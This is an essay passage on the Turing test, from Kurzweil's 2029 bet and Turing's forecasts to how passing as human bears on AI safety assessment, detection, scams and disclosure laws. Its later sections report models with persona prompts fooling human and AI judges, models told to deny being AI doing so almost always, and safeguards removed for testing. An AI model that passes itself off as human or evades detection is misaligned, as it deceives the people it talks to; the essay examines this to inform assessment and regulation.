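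Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rules, under which three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text message for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The Daily Dot reports that the computer has to convince two of the three judges. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, an interrogator split the time between two witnesses, giving each about two and a half minutes. The judges in the bet will have almost fifty times as long with each candidate.

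Long interviews give a judge time to catch contradictions and to try questions like French's. But with only three judges, a machine that had a 40 per cent chance of convincing each one independently would still convince at least two of them about 35 per cent of the time. One such trial would settle the bet without measuring very precisely how good the machine was.

GPT-4.5's pass doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet, because only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts, and the deadline is still three years away. Forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent, but gave an AI only a 12 per cent chance of meeting Suleyman's challenge in the same period.

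### Thirty per cent by the year 2000

Turing's best-known forecast, equivalent to a win rate of at least 30 per cent, is easier to satisfy than any of these tests. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36 per cent of its five-minute games, so it met the forecast but failed the 50 per cent standard. It met the forecast only narrowly, as the margin of error runs from about 28 to 44 per cent and its win rate among the students alone was 28 per cent. With the persona, it won 73 per cent and clearly met the forecast.

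The low threshold explains much of the argument over Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose makers and promoters said it had passed the test at the Royal Society in 2014. Three programmers gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, and 33 per cent of the judges took it for a human. The character's age and imperfect English made its mistakes easier to excuse. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered that the number was between two and four, maybe three, and asked about his profession.

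Turing's 30 per cent was a forecast, not a pass mark, and Goostman arguably fulfilled it, since the conversations lasted five minutes and each judge compared it with a human. But its 33 per cent came from only ten of 30 judges, and with a sample this small, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent. Goostman had scored 29 per cent at a similar contest in 2012, where one judge deciding differently could have raised its score to the 30 per cent threshold.

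ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent in Jones and Bergen's experiments, only a little below Turing's figure. Other simple chatbots had already exceeded Turing's figure under looser conditions, including one that convinced five out of ten judges in 1991. We can't say when the forecast first came true, because the result depends so heavily on the judges. The first large, controlled demonstration came in 2025, about 25 years later than Turing predicted.

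Turing also tied the forecast to a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits, roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer. LLaMa has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. Turing reported estimates of the brain's capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and LLaMa falls in the middle of that range. He favoured the lower values and thought that people used only a small fraction of this capacity for higher thinking.

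Turing may still have been right about how much storage is necessary. Jones and Bergen chose their models for performance, not small size, and nobody has established how small a program could be and still win 30 per cent of its games. At 16 bits per parameter, 10⁹ bits would hold a model with about 60 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than LLaMa.

Turing was much further off about speed, writing that it was "probably not necessary" to make the machines of 1950 any faster. For every word or part of a word it writes, a model like LLaMa performs roughly two calculations per parameter, or about 800 billion in total. The Manchester computer, at a generous estimate of a thousand calculations a second, would take around 25 years to write a single word.

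Turing's guess about how to build such a machine has held up far better. He expected that programmers would do best to build a machine that could learn, and that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Leon Bergen says much the same of language models in Johnson's article, where he admits that "we do not understand why we were successful".

### "At least 100 years"

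The forecast Turing gave Max Newman in 1952 now looks too cautious. Jones and Bergen let interrogators ask whatever they liked, and GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed after fifteen minutes, about 25 years before the earliest date he had predicted. Like the jurors Turing had in mind, most of their participants were not experts.

Temtsin and colleagues quote the same remark in support of patience, and their interrogators did have unlimited time. Turing may have had hours of questioning in mind, and no current model has faced that in a published three-party test. But Newman's condition was only that the machine stand any chance, and a machine that wins more than half its fifteen-minute games surely has some chance in a longer one.

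### Whether people say that machines think

Turing's remaining prediction was that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected both the use of words and educated opinion to change, and they have changed at different rates. The use of words has changed a good deal. Companies sell models with a "thinking" mode, and users say that a chatbot is thinking while they wait for its answer. But people who say this may not believe that the machine thinks, since people said that a slow computer was thinking long before language models existed.

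Educated opinion is still divided. Chen and his co-authors expected strong reactions to their claim about general intelligence and used part of their comment to explain those reactions. When OpenAI announced an era of artificial general intelligence, Live Science asked in the headline of *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* whether GPT-6 Astra had really demonstrated it. General intelligence is a stronger claim than thinking, so these disputes are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that anyone who seriously says machines think should still expect disagreement.

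Part of the reason may be that standards have changed. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence, or even superhuman. If so, Turing may have been right about how people of his century would describe such machines, but wrong to assume that later generations would apply the same standard. A poll on the question would have to distinguish people who use "thinking" casually from those who believe that machines really think.

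## Imitation, detection and safety assessment

Safety assessors want to know what harm a system could do and how easily someone could use it to cause that harm. The imitation game is relevant because a program that passes for a person could help to run scams or fill a forum with fake citizens. But few victims would get to question the program and a real person side by side, as the game's interrogator does. Many would only read what the program had written to someone else, and some would think they were talking to a friend.

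### Reading a conversation instead of holding it

In an early experiment, reported in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read Turing test transcripts were right less than half the time, well below the live interrogators. Readers might do worse because they can't choose the questions or press on a weak answer. But the two groups also came from different populations, which could have produced the gap.

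In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) removed this problem by drawing both groups from the same population. Fifty readers judged 50 transcripts each and were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the live interrogators. Chance could easily explain the difference. Either asking the questions yourself helps less than Turing supposed, or most interrogators don't know which questions to ask.

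The readers judged the best GPT-4o persona to be human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they did real people, but they recognised ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time. A convincing bot on a public forum can therefore mislead the many people who only read its exchanges as well as the few who reply to it.

### Models as judges

Researchers have tried using AI models to spot the machines that people miss, but the early results were poor. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same transcripts, it was right only 49 per cent of the time, largely because it called 81 per cent of the witnesses human. In the group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, AI judges also did consistently worse than people.

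Agarwal's *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (October 2026) reported that seven chatbots had caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. The underlying study, *When machines judge humanness* (2026), reports 238 tests, in each of which a chatbot asked a hidden participant up to ten questions. The two totals are consistent if each of the seven questioned 20 people (140 tests in all) and seven chatbots under two different prompts (98 tests). Müller's *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (2026) gives a detection rate of 6.1 per cent (three in 49) for chatbots with a minimal prompt and zero for those with detailed instructions on how to seem human.

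The judges were strongly biased towards rating participants as human, which explains some of their failure. On average they gave the AI participants an 88 per cent probability of being human and the real people 78 per cent. A general bias can't explain why the AI participants scored higher, but all 20 people belonged to the research group and may not have written like typical users. The judges were also models from 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5.

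Some newer models do much better. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games and asked which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original interrogators. The paired format alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 48 per cent on the same pairs.

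The persona prompt largely defeated the new judges too. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96 per cent against witnesses without a persona to 59 per cent against those with one, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93 to 58 per cent. The lower figures matter more for safety, because anyone using a model to deceive people would presumably give it a persona.

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89 per cent of pairs, and the persona made little difference. It did badly against ELIZA (59 per cent), whose text doesn't resemble a language model's. A forum moderator rarely has a matched pair to compare, and when GPTZero had to label single conversations, its accuracy fell to 77 per cent. If it makes both kinds of error equally often and one conversation in a hundred involves an AI, it would flag about 23 conversations in every hundred,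 and some 97 per cent of those flags would be false.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, help to explain why software can succeed where people fail. They point out that a judge may be unable to tell two texts apart because the texts contain no usable difference or because the judge misses one. To separate these cases, they collected short answers from people and GPT models to questions about stories involving deception or irony. They then showed pairs of answers to more than 3,800 people and to the models themselves.

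A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.3 per cent for GPT-4's. People picked up much less of this information. On a scale where zero means guessing, their sensitivity when looking for the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4's text to 0.27 with GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same scale when it was the judge. These were written answers to set questions, and live conversation may contain fewer such clues. But in this test, a machine came close to fooling people while software could still easily identify its text.

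### Other tasks and particular people

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) extended the idea beyond chat. It covers three language tasks (captioning images, associating words and conversing) and three visual ones (naming an image's main colour, listing objects and moving one's gaze around a picture). The study included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, most of whom saw one response at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

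Each task's score is the average of the share of human responses and the share of AI responses that judges correctly identified. A score of 50 per cent means that judges can't tell the two apart. Captioning and conversation both scored 57 per cent, and word association 53 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a system imitates people and how well it scores on standard measures. This is the most useful finding for an assessor, but their 2025 manuscript *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* makes the direct comparison only for image captioning, with nine systems. One system, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, but BLIP fooled more judges. A higher score therefore does not always mean better imitation, but the comparison is too narrow to show that the two are unrelated in general.

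Their conversation judges read finished exchanges between partners who weren't trying to expose each other. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 live, the judges were right every time, partly because the model sometimes answered a sensitive question by saying it was an AI. Judges made some mistakes in a follow-up that used Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off. The team also tested whether practice helps, which Jones and Bergen did not do in their three-party games. Judges who learned after each trial whether they had been right improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

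Impersonating a particular person is harder, and more useful for fraud. In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues first measured how well people do it. Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds in which one friend pretended to be another while the third tried to work out who was who. The interrogators were right in 17 of the 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

The team's system for imitating its lead author drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software gave the model the 50 most relevant passages from the archive. Friends and colleagues chose the system over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. The system's result against the author himself was also consistent with guessing.

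Even a larger study of this kind would leave out an important defence, which is that someone who doubts a message from a friend can ask about their shared past. The rules prescribed a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to stop interrogators from asking questions like what they had given the target for a birthday. An impersonator with the friend's message archive might know the answer, so the theft of such an archive would be a greater danger than the model alone.

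### Passing, persuading and sustaining a deception

A program may pass for human without being persuasive, or persuade people without hiding that it is a program. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points relative to a control group, and AI shifted them by a further 5.9 points. AI also did better at raising real donations. People rated it above the canvassers on all seven measured factors that could lead someone to give, including information about what a donation would achieve.

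To keep up a deception for weeks or months, a deceiver also has to remember what it told each person, repair the story when something contradicts it, and often act outside the conversation, for instance by opening accounts or moving money. A five-minute game tests almost none of this, and a fifteen-minute game tests only slightly more.

Criminals already use AI behind false identities. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) mentions romance scams, financial fraud using cloned voices, and synthetic identity theft. A romance scam depends on a story kept up over many conversations, but a person can plan the scam and keep the story consistent while a model writes the messages. The scam could therefore succeed even if the chatbot couldn't sustain the deception alone.

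The game also does not measure a model's inclinations. GPT-4.5 claimed to be human because Jones and Bergen told it to. That shows it can follow such an instruction, but not that it would deceive anyone unprompted. An assessor worried that a model might deceive its developers needs to watch what it does when nobody has asked it to pretend.

### What a pass or a fail tells an assessor

Passing the imitation game provides very little evidence about whether a model could break into a computer network, help to make a biological weapon or carry out AI research. Interrogators rarely tested knowledge or reasoning, and a model often did best by hiding its knowledge. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from 2024, passed when given the right persona. Far more capable models exist now, but if they also passed, the game would not show the difference in capability. To assess hacking or laboratory skills, an assessor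 has to set tasks that require them.

Safety assessors learn little about a large language model's other abilities from the fact that it passes the imitation game. Passing may require some general ability, and it does rule out a program as simple as ELIZA, but assessors already know that they are dealing with a large language model.

A fail is even less informative. GPT-4.5 passed only with the persona, so an assessor who had tried just the shorter prompt would have reported that the model couldn't pass. A criminal can easily try many prompts and keep the best one. Assessors therefore have to try hard to elicit the ability, by testing several personas and, where they can, a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Even then, a fail shows only that the prompts they tried didn't work. They should report the best result and how much effort it took.

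The game can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because interrogators know that one witness is a machine, while most targets of a scam have no such warning. A test for impersonation risk could use participants who don't expect an AI and measure whether they hand over information or money in a harmless simulation. This would reflect the harm more directly than a win rate does. Participants would consent to some deception beforehand and receive a full explanation afterwards.

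Developers' safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for, have treated persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI included it as a tracked risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

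None of these versions sets a threshold for passing as human. The omission is defensible because models have already crossed any such threshold, and the harm depends on how someone uses the ability. But impersonation can do damage without changing anyone's political opinions, and a framework that covers only manipulation could miss it.

### Counterfeit people and the duty to disclose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to stop programs from impersonating people. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he compared programs that pass for human with forged banknotes. Forgery harms more people than those who accept the notes, because enough of it destroys everyone's trust in money. Dennett feared that counterfeit people would also destroy the trust on which ordinary dealings and democratic government depend. He proposed severe penalties for making them and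 for passing them on, as with forged money.

The comparison with forgery doesn't depend on whether the machines think, so it is useful even to people who disagree about what passing the test shows. It fits less well when users want the pretence. Gausen and colleagues note that companion apps have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom enjoy a character that seems human. These users know they are talking to a program, so they haven't been deceived. A ban on making such programs would also come late, because anyone can already download LLaMA's weights and write it a persona.

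Legislators have mostly chosen the milder remedy of requiring disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people who interact directly with them learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026. California's narrower BOT Act, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

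Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, think these rules give too little guidance on how disclosure should work during a conversation. They propose that a model should always admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. It could still play a role and answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", but not to "Are you a human?"

One study asked six models whether they were AIs, using 20 versions of the question. As ordinary assistants, most models admitted to being an AI almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a name, sex and age, the rate fell below 50 per cent for most models. When the instructions also told the model not to say it was an AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding a line that told the models always to disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25 per cent. The tests used single questions in English,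 and persistent questioning might produce more admissions.

Developers could train models to resist such instructions, and Gausen and colleagues suggest several ways to do it. This would stop casual misuse through a company's own service, but it would do much less against a determined fraudster, who can retrain a downloaded model or put a filter between the model and the victim. A law that requires a label will not deter someone already committing fraud either, although it gives prosecutors another charge and obliges honest companies to comply.

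Disclosure also fails people who don't notice it or never think to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of kidnapping scams in which a caller uses a clone of a relative's voice to demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the voice belongs to an AI. On-screen labels can be small, and people stop noticing them after a while. Even a user who has read the label can be persuaded, because the label contains no rebuttal to the chatbot's arguments.
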